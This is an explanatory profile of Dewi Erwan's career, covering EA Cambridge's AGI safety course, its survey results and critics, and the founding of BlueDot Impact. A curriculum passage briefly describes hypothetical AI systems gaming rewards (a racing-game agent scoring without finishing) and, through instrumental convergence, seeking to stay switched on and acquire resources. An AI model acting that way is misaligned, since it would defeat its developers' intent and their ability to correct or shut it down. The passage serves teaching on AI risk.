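# Dewi Erwan's career, from Effective Altruism Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

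## Erwan's education and work at Effective Altruism Cambridge

Dewi Erwan is a co-founder and the chief executive of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses for people who want to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and biological catastrophe. They previously ran Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge), a community group in Cambridge, England, where they and the AI researcher Richard Ngo organised one of the first structured courses on AI safety. Erwan is originally from Wales. *Dewi Erwan*, a profile page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, describes their focus as drawing talented people into the field and helping them quickly find where they can contribute most.

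AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some people do technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Others work on governance, which covers laws, standards and company policy. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can do. In 2020 few people worked on any of this, and newcomers had to piece the subject together from blog posts and papers or ask a researcher to explain it. Erwan has spent most of his career trying to change such conditions through field-building, which brings people, training, money and organisations into a young field but leaves the research to others.

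The Cambridge group belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement focused first on charitable giving. *What's bad about being good?*, from the University of St Andrews, lists two early milestones: the founding of GiveWell in 2007 and of Giving What We Can in 2009. GiveWell looks for outstanding charities, and Giving What We Can, started by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Many members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and so turned to dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI.

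Local groups introduce newcomers to these ideas through talks, discussion courses and careers advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which funds and advises such groups, counted about 250 active groups in 42 countries in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*. By then it was putting more of its effort into students. In a 2021 post about its grants, it listed Cambridge among 17 "focus universities", which it had picked mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates.

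### Education

Erwan studied at Durham University. Two profile sites list a Master of Arts in Risk there, which combined international relations and geography, but they disagree about the earlier engineering degree, so its title is unconfirmed. The Org's *Dewi E* lists a Bachelor of Engineering with honours in mechanical and electrical engineering, completed in June 2019, and dates the master's to September 2020. Happenstance's *Dewi Erwan* instead lists a Master of Engineering in new and renewable energy engineering. This profile cites Erwan's own website, which makes it more credible, but it was generated automatically, and such summaries can garble details.

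The Org also lists Erwan as a director at St Chad's College, one of Durham's colleges, and Happenstance mentions a role in its governance. Neither site lists any study at Cambridge. Erwan seems to have come to the Cambridge group from outside, as a paid organiser.

### Running the Cambridge group

The Centre for Effective Altruism funded Erwan's post through its Community Building Grants, which pay the salaries of part-time and full-time organisers of local groups. In 2020 the centre ran open hiring rounds for New York City and Cambridge, through which Arushi Gupta, Aaron Mayer and Erwan became full-time organisers. The centre thought that both cities would probably have gone without a grant if it had not helped the groups find organisers. The whole programme cost $1.32 million that year and paid for the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers in 20 groups.

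The month Erwan started is unconfirmed, but autumn 2020 is likely. Their master's ended that September, and they say they were discussing the state of AI safety in Cambridge with Ngo in November. It is also unclear when they took the title of executive director. They no longer held it by 30 November 2022, when the podcast Hear This Idea introduced them in *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) as the group's previous executive director and a co-founder of BlueDot, which dates from that year.

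The group was incorporated as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC on 30 September 2021, according to *MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC*, its Companies House entry in the British company register. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a British company with a social purpose.) Companies House lists Erwan and Eve McCormick as directors from that day, and records that McCormick left the board on 5 June 2023. The Org lists Will Aldred as a community builder and director of research at EA Cambridge.

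Robert Harling, a former economic consultant, was the group's community manager for a time. He became a director of the company in June 2023, the same week McCormick left, and later moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he leads the events team. The company changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC in May 2024. Erwan was still a director after the change, well over a year after he left his executive post.

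Funding came from within the effective altruism movement. The Community Building Grant was still running in 2021, and late that year the company won $200,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement. The fund's managers, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, explain in *September-December 2021* that the money was for an office, facilitators for the group's courses and several full-time employees. Buck Shlegeris, one of the two managers who assessed the application, gave the group's AGI safety course as the main example of its good work and called its leaders "energetic, enterprising, and competent".

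The size of the grant is more significant than its approval, since the fund accepted 78.5 per cent of applications in that round. Cambridge received about 8 per cent of the $2.4 million the fund gave out, at a time when most of its grants to student groups were under $30,000. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, also supported the group. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*, a page from after Erwan's time, credits Open Philanthropy with making much of the group's work possible.

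### The EA Fellowship

The group's standard offering to newcomers was the EA Fellowship, a reading and discussion course that requires an application and usually lasts about eight weeks. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted at least 184 people who finished one through a local group in the summer of 2020, and expected about 430 more to finish by the end of December. At the time, the centre was testing a revised curriculum at a handful of universities, including Cambridge.

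EA Cambridge has described how a later, six-week version works. Fellows spend two or three hours a week preparing. They then meet for an hour and a half in a group of three to seven, with an experienced facilitator, and they commit themselves in advance to attending every session. The course is free and open to students at any stage as well as to other residents of Cambridge. Its topics follow a fixed order:

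- Week 1: why some ways of helping do far more good than others
- Week 2: global poverty, and how to estimate the size of an effect
- Week 3: whether to care impartially about others, including animals, and how to reason about uncertain results
- Week 4: longtermism and forecasting
- Week 5: advanced AI
- Week 6: doubts and counterarguments

Participants in such a course learn mostly from the readings. A facilitator has to know the material and keep the conversation on track, but does not have to lecture or write anything new. An organiser can therefore add a small group whenever another facilitator is available, and can change the course's subject by changing the readings.

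Several organisers adapted the fellowship format to single problems at about the same time. *Cause-specific fellowships*, an undated planning document for people who ran EA groups, lists 11 courses at Oxford, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere that kept the weekly meetings, small groups and set curriculum but covered one problem instead of the movement's general ideas. Erwan is listed beside three, more than anyone else: AGI safety (with Ngo), effective giving and global poverty, and China and global cooperation. Commenting as DE on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Erwan also mentioned plans for an introductory biosecurity reading group at "our local EA group" (*All of DE's Comments + Replies*).

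When the planning document circulated, it was still unclear whether such courses worked. The document called for organisers to find out whether participants benefited, whether the courses changed anyone's career or donations, and whether creating a community around a single cause was a good idea in the first place. It proposed that every organiser ask participants the same few questions so that they could pool the answers.

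### The argument for groups built around one problem

Writing as DE, Erwan commented on an EA Forum post whose author valued the philosophers in effective altruism but doubted that their ideas had to be so central when the aim was to mobilise broader resources. Erwan agreed, and said they were often frustrated by conversations and outreach that "front-load specific moral beliefs".

Erwan argued that people can make career choices that do a great deal of good without first accepting a particular moral theory, so it is not obvious that recruiters need to begin with one. Erwan also argued that some audiences have little taste for philosophy, naming engineers and entrepreneurs, two groups they thought the movement needed, and called the philosophical opening "actively counter-productive" with them. Erwan, who had trained as an engineer, linked to other sources for the claim that such people were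 in demand, but relied on personal experience for the claim that philosophy puts them off.

In the Cambridge version of the EA Fellowship described above, a software engineer interested in AI would spend four weeks on charity, impartiality, animals and the distant future before the programme covered AI.

Erwan conceded that the opposite approach could go wrong too. A career may do the most good only if the person keeps reconsidering the long-term goal, and someone who came for a single problem may never have learned to do that. He also granted that strong shared moral beliefs can help a community cooperate. Finally, he conceded that in fields where a well-meant action can do serious damage, someone who takes expected value seriously, weighing every possible outcome by its probability, may hold back when an enthusiast would go ahead.

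This is the most awkward concession for Erwan's work, because biosecurity and AI safety are both fields of that kind. A biologist who publishes a method for making a pathogen more transmissible, to warn others about it, also shows readers how to do it.

For that reason Erwan advised student organisers to introduce philosophy later, not to avoid it. Organisers would first find the message that interests a given audience and later, where the work requires it, see how willing each person is to think hard about doing the most impartial good. Erwan added that the right mix depends on the problem, the kinds of people it will need in the long run and the community already working on it. This position differs from the standard fellowship on whether people need the moral framework before they choose a problem or can pick it up along the way. Erwan's answer varies with the problem, and the comment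 does not give one for any particular problem.

Erwan then responded to a proposal that EA funders should pay for student groups devoted to single important issues, as well as general EA groups. They said this had already begun. Their own organisation, which they did not name, concentrated on such communities and had separate full-time staff for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change, and alternative proteins and farmed animal welfare. EA donors had funded the organisation generously. Erwan also hoped for student groups resembling Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities.

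In a neighbouring comment, Erwan also wanted more people to picture the world with a given problem solved and then ask what team could bring that about over ten years, instead of starting from the resources at hand, as people usually did.

Erwan's comment on philosophy is undated, but they probably wrote it between the end of 2021 and the autumn of 2022, while the Cambridge courses were turning into BlueDot. They mention full-time staff for each cause, which suggests a date after the Infrastructure Fund's grant in late 2021. Its place in Erwan's list of comments shows that it is older than one in which they defend the choice of the name BlueDot and refer to discussions in August and September "of this year", which must be 2022.

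### The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and ERA

Erwan was also involved in the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a related project for people who wanted to do research. CERI dealt with existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Olivia Benoit, who at one point was mainly responsible for running CERI, also sat on EA Cambridge's committee.

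Unlike the EA Fellowship, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) fellowship paid participants to do research. In 2022 CERI advertised a ten-week programme in Cambridge, from July to September, with mentors and places open to undergraduates. This cost far more than a reading group. Open Philanthropy's support for the fellowship had reached nearly $750,000 by mid-2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the initiative.

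Erwan's role was biosecurity adviser. Hear This Idea listed it as current in November 2022, after Erwan had left the executive post at EA Cambridge, but its start and end dates are unconfirmed. The role fits their interest in biosecurity during these years, also seen in the planned reading group and the biosecurity staff post.

By the next summer, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) was hosting the fellowship under a new name. *Announcing the ERA Cambridge Summer Research Fellowship* advertised eight paid weeks from 3 July to 25 August 2023, and ERA Cambridge described the programme as the former CERI Fellowship. In 2024 ERA narrowed its focus to AI safety and governance. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was one of several Cambridge University centres it worked with that year.

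The Org lists Erwan as a founding member of ERA Cambridge, and Happenstance mentions a role in managing its research. Neither site gives dates. ERA took over a programme that CERI had started, so "founding member" may refer to Erwan's part in the earlier initiative as much as to work under the new name.

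## The first AGI safety course, 2020 to 2021

The AGI safety course that Erwan ran at EA Cambridge began as an attempt to fix a reading group. In 2020 the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post its members had read. Keen newcomers came but did not return. Nobody had introduced them to the subject, and it was unclear whether they needed to understand machine learning. Regular members had large gaps in their knowledge, and the gaps differed from person to person. The most experienced people learned little and kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Jamie Bernardi, who ran a reading group on technical AI safety papers in the city and later co-founded BlueDot Impact with Erwan, describes the same problems.

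In November 2020 Erwan talked this over with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum, and Erwan organised the course. They borrowed the EA Fellowship's format of set readings and small weekly groups. Erwan later compared the state of the field to a physicist urging everyone to take up quantum physics when no university teaches it.

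### The pilot, and two accounts of how it began

Erwan and Ngo first tried the course on people who might help teach the next round. They contacted leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, and ten signed up. From January to March 2021, Ngo led one group of five for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, led the other. Ngo then heavily revised the curriculum.

This account comes from a retrospective that Erwan wrote in late 2021, which Hear This Idea linked in the notes to its interview with them a year later. Bernardi remembers the beginning differently. In a forum post read aloud on The Nonlinear Library podcast in March 2024, he recalled that Erwan had tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge and was preparing a larger one there when the pandemic arrived. Erwan therefore took applications online, "partly by accident", and 230 people applied.

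The dates support Erwan's account. Britain first went into lockdown in March 2020, eight months before the conversation with Ngo, so the pandemic cannot have interrupted a course that grew out of that conversation. Erwan also wrote within a year of the events, and Bernardi commented on a draft of the retrospective at the time. Bernardi (2023) adds in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, that his future co-founder already had prototype courses when they met and needed someone to run the one on AI safety. Bernardi may therefore have known about the pilot mostly from others. His "couple of groups" matches the pilot's two groups of five, and England was in lockdown again while those groups met, which could explain why his account mentions the pandemic.

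Both men's accounts agree that the original aim was local and that demand surprised Erwan. Later summaries are less exact. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists only reading groups in 2021 and a "first AI safety course" in 2022. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), Erwan called the 2022 course the second iteration, although their own retrospective had counted it as the third. Leaving out the pilot would explain the lower number.

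### The curriculum

Ngo wrote very little new material. He chose existing papers, blog posts and lectures, put them in order and explained how they fitted together. By the end of November 2021 he had published a version for the coming round with this sequence:

- Week 0 (optional): the basics of machine learning
- Week 1: what AGI might be, and when it might arrive
- Week 2: how AI systems could come to have goals that people did not intend
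- Week 3: how such systems could cause a catastrophe, and the main types of solution
- Week 4: training AI on human behaviour and feedback
- Week 5: splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check
- Week 6: research on the inner workings of neural networks, and mathematical theories of agents
- Week 7: AI governance
- Week 8, several weeks later: participants' own projects

The second week contains most of the case for worrying about AGI, in three steps. The first is the problem of outer alignment. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for good results, but it is hard to specify a reward that captures everything people want from a complicated task. A system rewarded for points in a racing game, for example, may find a way to score without finishing the race. The second is the problem of inner alignment. A system trained on the right reward may still learn to pursue some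 other goal, because training selects for behaviour that many different goals can produce. The third is instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, so even a harmless-sounding mistake in its goals could make it dangerous.

Someone who had taken the course earlier that year noticed a gap in this argument. The week's required readings now assumed that an AGI would have large-scale goals, without mentioning that anyone doubted it. Ngo agreed that participants should consider whether this was true and replaced one reading with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that discusses the question.

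Reliance on existing texts helps explain why this course got going when an earlier one had not. RAISE, a project to build an online AI safety course, closed in 2019. According to Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, it shut down after its own attempt at a study found no significant improvement. Habryka replied to Leong that he had doubted the project mainly because its staff seemed to have no experience of alignment research. In November 2021 RAISE's organiser compared the two projects in a note at the top of *RAISE post-mortem* and concluded that the main difference was that the Cambridge team had used other people's materials, while RAISE had tried to create its own. The organiser was surprised that the main difference was not money, time or senior staff, and was "honestly perplexed" that nobody involved in RAISE had thought of using existing materials. Ngo explained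 that he had copied the format from EA university programmes, had no time to write much, and had asked himself what would have helped him most when he was starting out.

Other groups could copy the course for the same reason. At Harvard and MIT, about 15 students had been reading alignment papers together weekly. Organisers there adapted the Cambridge course and within three months had over 230 applicants, of whom they enrolled about 130 in 13 groups, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The structured course clearly drew far more people than the reading group had, but only about 60 were still attending when the update came out.

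### The summer round

Erwan opened applications for the second round in late May 2021 and advertised it through AI safety mailing lists and EA groups. They expected about 50 applicants. The retrospective gives the actual number as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and does not explain the difference. Erwan suspected that lockdowns had made people unusually keen on online programmes.

They accepted 168 participants, a little under two-thirds of applicants, and recruited 28 facilitators. The number of facilitators limited how many participants they could accept. Five of the 28 led two groups each, so there were 33 groups of about five people.

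Erwan tried to group people by level, since the reading group had failed by mixing them. They ranked participants and facilitators by estimated knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. They then divided the list into batches of 15 participants and three facilitators of similar rank. Everyone in a batch filled in an online form with the hours they were free. Thomas Woodside had written a scheduling program for the course, and he used it to find three meeting times that each suited five participants and a facilitator.

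Facilitators had a guide with prompts for each week and could attend a one-hour workshop to practise handling a difficult discussion. In mid-July Ngo gave an introductory talk on machine learning for those who needed it. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading and met their group on Zoom for an hour and a half. Most groups studied technical alignment. Three of the facilitators specialised in policy, and governance groups replaced the last three weeks with a short governance curriculum.

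Erwan also arranged five talks by researchers, which drew about 30 people each, and two online socials, which drew about ten. After the discussions ended, participants could spend roughly ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least 75 per cent of the discussions, which in a seven-week course means missing no more than one. This is a high rate for a free online course that anyone could quit without penalty. Bernardi later put completion of large open online courses at around 20 per cent. Comparing the two rates overstates Cambridge's success, however, because open courses let anybody enrol, while Erwan selected participants from applicants.

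### What the survey found

By mid-November 83 participants had filled in the feedback form. They were mostly in their mid-twenties, and 82 per cent were men. On a ten-point scale they gave their facilitators 8.4, the discussions 7.8 and the readings 7.5. The projects scored 6.6, and most of the low marks came from people who had not finished one. The written exercises scored 5.7, and many participants skipped them because facilitators never brought them up.

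Respondents estimated that they had been 57.5 per cent likely to pursue a career in AI safety before the course and were 68 per cent likely to do so after it, a rise of 10.5 percentage points that Erwan reported as a 10 per cent increase. Both estimates come from the form that participants filled in at the end. Erwan preferred this to taking the "before" figure from the application form, because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. Asking afterwards also introduces bias, because someone who has just spent a summer on a course may remember having been less committed beforehand, which makes the course seem more worthwhile.

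The rise among those who replied is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 26 points before and 22 after. But even if each person's two answers were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be under 4 points, compared with a rise of 10.5.

The missing replies from another 85 participants matter much more, because this group probably includes most of the people who drifted away. If the course did not change their plans, the average rise across all 168 participants falls to about 5 points. If their interest dropped by 10 points, the rise disappears.

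Erwan also had no comparison group. People who apply for an AI safety course are already becoming more interested in the subject, and some would have become more committed over the summer without it. He had turned away 90 or 100 applicants, many of whom he thought were good. Asking them the same questions in the autumn would have shown roughly what happens to interested people who don't take the course, although the two groups would have differed in experience.

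The comments give a better sense of how the course might have made a difference. One participant expected that without it they would have spent another year or two reading papers occasionally, with less idea of which ones mattered. Another had planned to leave a job in early 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and the weekly meetings helped them act on that plan. A third had considered the field for five years and decided that it was not for them, which lowers the average but is useful to learn in seven weeks. Erwan chose the published comments to show a range of views, so we cannot infer from them how common each experience was.

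The 15 facilitators who returned their own form gave a more cautious estimate. On average, they thought 1.5 people in their group were at least 80 per cent likely to go into AI safety. All of these figures concern intentions. The 2022 course was the first for which Erwan later counted who was working in the field.

The survey also asked whether the course had changed how people saw the risks of AI. Of the 83 people who replied, 42 per cent (about 35) were more concerned, 49 per cent had not changed their minds, 5 per cent (about four) were less concerned and 4 per cent were unsure. Those who had become more concerned mentioned the many ways things could go wrong, the lack of concrete paths to safety and how few people were working on the problem. Those who had become less concerned felt that they understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagree.

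A shift in this direction is expected from a course whose readings mostly argue that the danger is real, and the shift cannot show that those arguments are sound. Erwan seems to have recognised this. In the retrospective, they left open whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against working on AI safety. They also thought it plausible that many participants could do more good in another field, and wanted participants to reach their own view instead of deferring to a consensus in effective altruism.

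It is harder to say how much participants learned, because Erwan did not test them. Many said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, two central ideas in the curriculum. Erwan planned to check people's understanding of the main concepts in future rounds.

### Erwan's list of mistakes

Erwan published a long list of things that had gone wrong with the course and put the lack of a proper team at the top. They had delegated many individual tasks, but nobody else was responsible for a whole area such as socials, talks or rescheduling. A participant who could not make a session had to message Erwan, persuade the whole group to move it, or miss it. Erwan thought a team would have prevented or reduced many of the other problems.

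The application form asked open questions, such as what applicants would like to learn about AI safety, and some people wrote at length while others wrote a sentence. This made it slow to judge applicants' backgrounds and led to inconsistent decisions. Erwan believed the organisers had probably rejected good candidates for being brief. The same vague answers fed into the rankings used to assign people to groups, and a few groups dwindled away while others did well.

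Scheduling went badly outside Britain. The online form showed people in India only one hour of the day instead of 24, so Erwan had to collect their availability through another service and enter it by hand. For people in California, the Sunday column continued into Monday without a label. The form also showed the dates of the first week, and some people thought they should give their availability for that week only.

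Erwan also did not properly announce the details of the projects until about the sixth week, and many participants wanted more time or help with them. A talk on how to choose research that leads to practical results came near the end of the project period, too late to help participants choose their projects. Erwan admitted that the organisers had put off arranging it. Participants often named new contacts as one of the main benefits of the course, but there were only two socials, and the free version of the app that paired people for one-to-one calls could match only 24 of the roughly 200 people involved.

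Most of these problems arose because one organiser had too much to do, and money and staff could fix them. Erwan promised a team for the next round, rewrote the application form, began work on new scheduling software and offered each facilitator £800. The course's size was a harder problem. He could not decide whether to aim for a thousand or more participants a year or to concentrate on the most promising applicants, and he doubted that anyone could identify those applicants accurately.

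### Two early criticisms

Some people in the field thought the course should not exist. Bernardi reports two early objections and the replies he and Erwan gave.

The first was that serious people could already teach themselves. Most AI safety researchers had learned the subject by working through the original papers and posts, and some suspected that anyone capable of contributing would do the same. Leong had listed this among the possible reasons for doubting RAISE. Bernardi concedes that a person willing to work everything out from the sources was probably likely to become a good researcher, and that in the early days there were few places for people to go after the course. But he answers that even very able people waste time building their own curriculum and may never find the most important texts. A field also eventually needs many people, and outsiders can criticise its ideas more easily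 once someone has laid them out.

The argument about time is the strongest of these, and participants' comments support it. Several thought they would have read the same material eventually, but months or years later. Other reading lists do little to weaken this argument. A commenter on Bernardi's post pointed out that three organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had published study guides by 2017, but participants in 2021 valued having a weekly appointment that made them do the reading, which no list can provide.

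The argument about numbers was weaker in 2021. More trained people help a field only if it can use them, and Erwan mentions in his retrospective how few jobs there were. The critics may also have been right that the difficulty of entering the field acted as a filter. A course makes entry easier for everyone, including people who would not have persisted alone, and employers then need another way to tell applicants apart.

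The second criticism was that the course would do harm by drawing attention to AGI. Before ChatGPT, few people thought AGI might be within reach. A course that presented it as possible and extremely powerful could inspire some people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi considers this worry reasonable, but responds that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety and were not merely curious about what AGI could do. Bernardi also argues that any extra attention from the course hardly mattered once ChatGPT had put AGI in the news.

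Neither answer is very strong. The first depends on what people wrote in their applications, which Erwan reasonably distrusted as a guide to career plans because applicants wanted to be accepted. Sincere intentions can also change. Erwan suggested that participants who could not find a job in AI safety build up their machine learning skills first, and those skills also qualify people to make AI more powerful. The retrospective lists work at machine learning laboratories among the course's successes without separating safety jobs from others.

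The second answer could not justify the original decision, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after the summer round. The course's small size would have been a better defence in 2021. It had 168 participants, most of whom had probably heard of AGI before they applied, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were already openly trying to build it. Bernardi acknowledges that their replies did not satisfy everyone. He and Erwan went ahead because they thought making the field easier to enter was worth the risk.

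## Co-founding BlueDot Impact in 2022

In August 2022 Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that took over the courses begun at EA Cambridge. Bernardi gives that date in the article for his college's magazine, as does BlueDot Impact's job advertisement *AI Governance Specialist* (2023). *BlueDot Impact*, an entry on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives 2023. This is probably a mistake, because Erwan appeared on a podcast as a co-founder in November 2022.

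In BlueDot Impact's launch post, the founders explained that they wanted to "focus solely on the courses", having run the AGI safety course and a similar one on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products). EA Cambridge also had to support local students, while many people on the courses lived far from Cambridge. According to the job advertisement, students and professionals all over the world turned out to face the same difficulties as students at the university. The separation seems to have been friendly, since Erwan was still a director of the Cambridge group's company in 2024.

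BlueDot's launch post describes the aim as getting more people to work on pressing problems "in an informed way" and does not mention effective altruism. This fits Erwan's view that recruiters need not begin with moral philosophy, but the founders did not give it as a reason for leaving.

They spent several months preparing for the launch. They worked with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging, set up a formal process for designing courses, and collected jobs and other opportunities for people who finished. They also built better ways for participants to meet and put together a permanent team. Erwan had called the lack of a team the main failing of the summer 2021 course.

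In the November 2022 interview with Hear This Idea, Erwan discussed the new organisation, how to turn pilots into larger programmes, which skills effective altruism lacked, and how its members could set goals more strategically. Erwan recommended *Theory of Change*, an essay in which the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz advises people to start from the change they want and work backwards to what they can do now. Erwan had made much the same argument on the EA Forum. The programme notes also link to material on Minerva University, which teaches in small online seminars, a format close to BlueDot's own. At the time, BlueDot offered courses on AGI and alternative proteins, and listed a course on global biological catastrophes as "coming soon".

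### The dispute over the name

A Canadian company that tracks disease outbreaks was already called BlueDot. Its founder, the physician Kamran Khan, told Canadian members of parliament that it existed to develop new ways to prepare for and respond to outbreaks, according to openparliament.ca. Erwan's organisation planned to teach biosecurity, so the two would deal with some of the same people.

The first comment under BlueDot Impact's launch post asked why the founders had chosen the name despite this. Erwan replied that they did not expect serious problems and were taking steps to limit confusion. They had consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity. They would always write "BlueDot Impact" in full, use branding very different from the company's, and present the project as educational and covering many problems. For the time being, the public would mostly see the names of individual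 courses. Erwan had started thinking about alternative names in summer 2021, and both the team and the people they surveyed overwhelmingly preferred "BlueDot Impact".

Erwan also wrote that they had discussed the clash "with the other BlueDot" in August and September, and had "ultimately decided to move forward". Another reader asked whether this meant that the company was happy for them to use the name, or that it had objected and the founders had gone ahead anyway. Erwan did not answer in the thread. A third person, who knew both organisations through work in biosecurity, was "a little annoyed" by the choice.

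Erwan's reasons address how to avoid confusion but not whether the company agreed, which is unconfirmed. Some of the safeguards also weakened later. BlueDot Impact ran a course on pandemics, the company's own subject, and left "Impact" out of its web domain and the title of its audio series, BlueDot Narrated. Erwan had warned that the course names might not remain the main public brands.

### Bernardi and Saunter

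Bernardi had meant to become a researcher. He studied physics at St John's College, Cambridge, graduated in 2019 and spent two years as a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a local start-up, where he wrote software that recognised sounds such as breaking glass and barking dogs. During the pandemic he also worked part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a "pessimistic" learning algorithm, which assumes the worst case and requests human help if it predicts that its next action might cause harm. Bernardi applied for a grant to continue this work full-time, left his job and hoped to do a doctorate afterwards.

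Bernardi was working independently in Cambridge when he met Erwan and Saunter, who had been two years behind him at St John's. He agreed to run the AI safety course because he had spent four years getting to the forefront of the field and thought newcomers needed a faster route. He started in 2021 and planned to continue his research alongside the course, but demand grew so sharply that teaching soon displaced his research.

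Bernardi and Saunter divided BlueDot's work by subject. Bernardi became AI safety lead and kept the course up to date with advice from researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the RAND research institute and Cambridge's machine learning group. Saunter was biosecurity lead by September 2024, when Tech Can't Save Us interviewed him for *Courses on AI Safety and Biosecurity with Will Saunter* (2024), but it is unclear when he took on that subject. He may have begun with alternative proteins, since a photograph in Bernardi's article shows the pair flying to San Francisco to meet people working on AI and alternative proteins.

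Erwan and Ngo had replaced the AI safety reading group with a course more than a year before BlueDot existed. The account in the podcast's notes, that Saunter turned a university reading group into BlueDot's courses, is therefore too simple, at least for AI safety.

### The 2022 alignment course

In early 2022, while still at EA Cambridge, Erwan and Bernardi received 450 applications for their largest course so far, a new round on AI alignment that again used a curriculum by Ngo. They offered places to 342 people, up from 168 the summer before. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an event notice from Catalyze Impact, gives 400 participants for the first course of 2022. The figure of 342 is more reliable, because Erwan later used it as the basis for tracing what happened to each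 person.

Erwan described the course's weaknesses two years later on BlueDot Impact's blog. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one then worked full-time on logistics for three months. This left little time for events or for helping the keenest participants. The organisers struggled to find enough good facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. The curriculum was a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended discussion questions. Nobody knew who had done the reading, and often nobody knew who had turned up, because most facilitators ignored the attendance form.

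These problems help explain why the founders wanted an organisation that did nothing else. BlueDot later automated most of the administration and recruited part-time and full-time teaching fellows, who each led five to ten groups. It also began recording attendance and breaking up groups with too few attendees.

During 2022 the team also turned AI governance into a separate course. The subject had been an optional week of the alignment course, and many participants wanted more.

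### What participants did next

Erwan published a follow-up, *2022 AI Alignment Course*, on 21 June 2024. It compares how many of the 342 people were working on AI safety when accepted and about two years later. For the first count, the team used each person's application, including their CV or LinkedIn profile, experience and career plans. For the second, they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed former participants in January 2024.

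They put the 342 people into these groups:

- 18 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted.
- 85 wanted to work on it and had tentative plans, and were doing so roughly full-time by 2024.
- 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, or had made no career plans, and were also doing so by 2024.
- The remaining 219 were not working on it full-time in 2024.

The first three groups total 123 people. Erwan reports this as 37 per cent of the course, up from 5 per cent, although 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent. Counting all 123 also assumes that the 18 people who started in the field all stayed there.

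The increase is large and probably not caused by the counting method. Applicants had every reason to mention any experience, so the team probably missed few people in the first count. The second count is less certain because the course's own organisers decided what counted as work motivated by AI safety, and a person's website may not make this clear.

The course's share of the increase is harder to work out. Four in five people who entered the field already wanted to when they applied, and some would have found a way in without help. AI safety also went from a specialist concern to a subject for governments after the release of ChatGPT. Bernardi admits he had expected it to remain niche well into the 2020s. More people would probably have moved into AI safety between 2022 and 2024 even without a course.

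Erwan accounts for part of this in the follow-up. For the 85 who already had plans, Erwan claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. For the other 20, Erwan claims a decisive effect, based on their plans in January 2022 and their survey answers in 2024. In the main text on BlueDot Impact's blog, Erwan writes that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be working on AI safety, but in the conclusion counts all 20.

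Even the lower estimate would be a good result for a cheap course. If the course brought in 20 people who would not have come otherwise, it cost about £7,500 per person. If "most" means only 11, it cost nearly £14,000 per person. These figures depend on whether the organisers judged those few people correctly, and former participants who liked the course may give it too much credit for a decision they made over two years.

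As in 2021, the team could have used the rejected applicants as a comparison group. It could have searched for the current jobs of all 108 in the same way. That comparison would probably have favoured the course, since the organisers had tried to choose the stronger candidates, so a small gap between the groups would have been strong evidence that the course made little difference. The team could also have compared people who attended regularly with people who dropped out, if anyone had kept proper attendance records.

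The follow-up's original title referred to the share of participants "having an impact". One reader objected that working on AI safety is not the same as having an impact, which people can do in many other ways. The reader liked the course but found the post too much like marketing to trust. Erwan changed the title to "working on AI safety", which is what the team had measured.

### Participants' criticisms in 2023

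In *Thread* (2023), Clifford asked other people who had taken the alignment course to share their thoughts on the EA Forum. Most were glad they had taken it. They had learned the field's vocabulary and main approaches, and the weekly meetings made them do the reading. One person valued being able to misuse terms and be corrected. They usually prepared two or three hours for each session and found that extra work kept being useful.

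The main complaint was that the course did not examine its premise enough. One participant had hoped for more on the arguments for and against AI as a threat to humanity's survival, but found little and so did not change their mind much. Another wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some to its version. The same person thought parts of the course, such as the material on adversarial techniques for overseeing AI, were of little use to someone still deciding how serious the danger was.

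Most people need to decide whether anyone should do alignment research before they change careers to do it. The course's designers could reasonably reply that their course was an introduction to the research, not a debate about that question. Erwan had already wondered in 2021 whether the question needed a separate programme.

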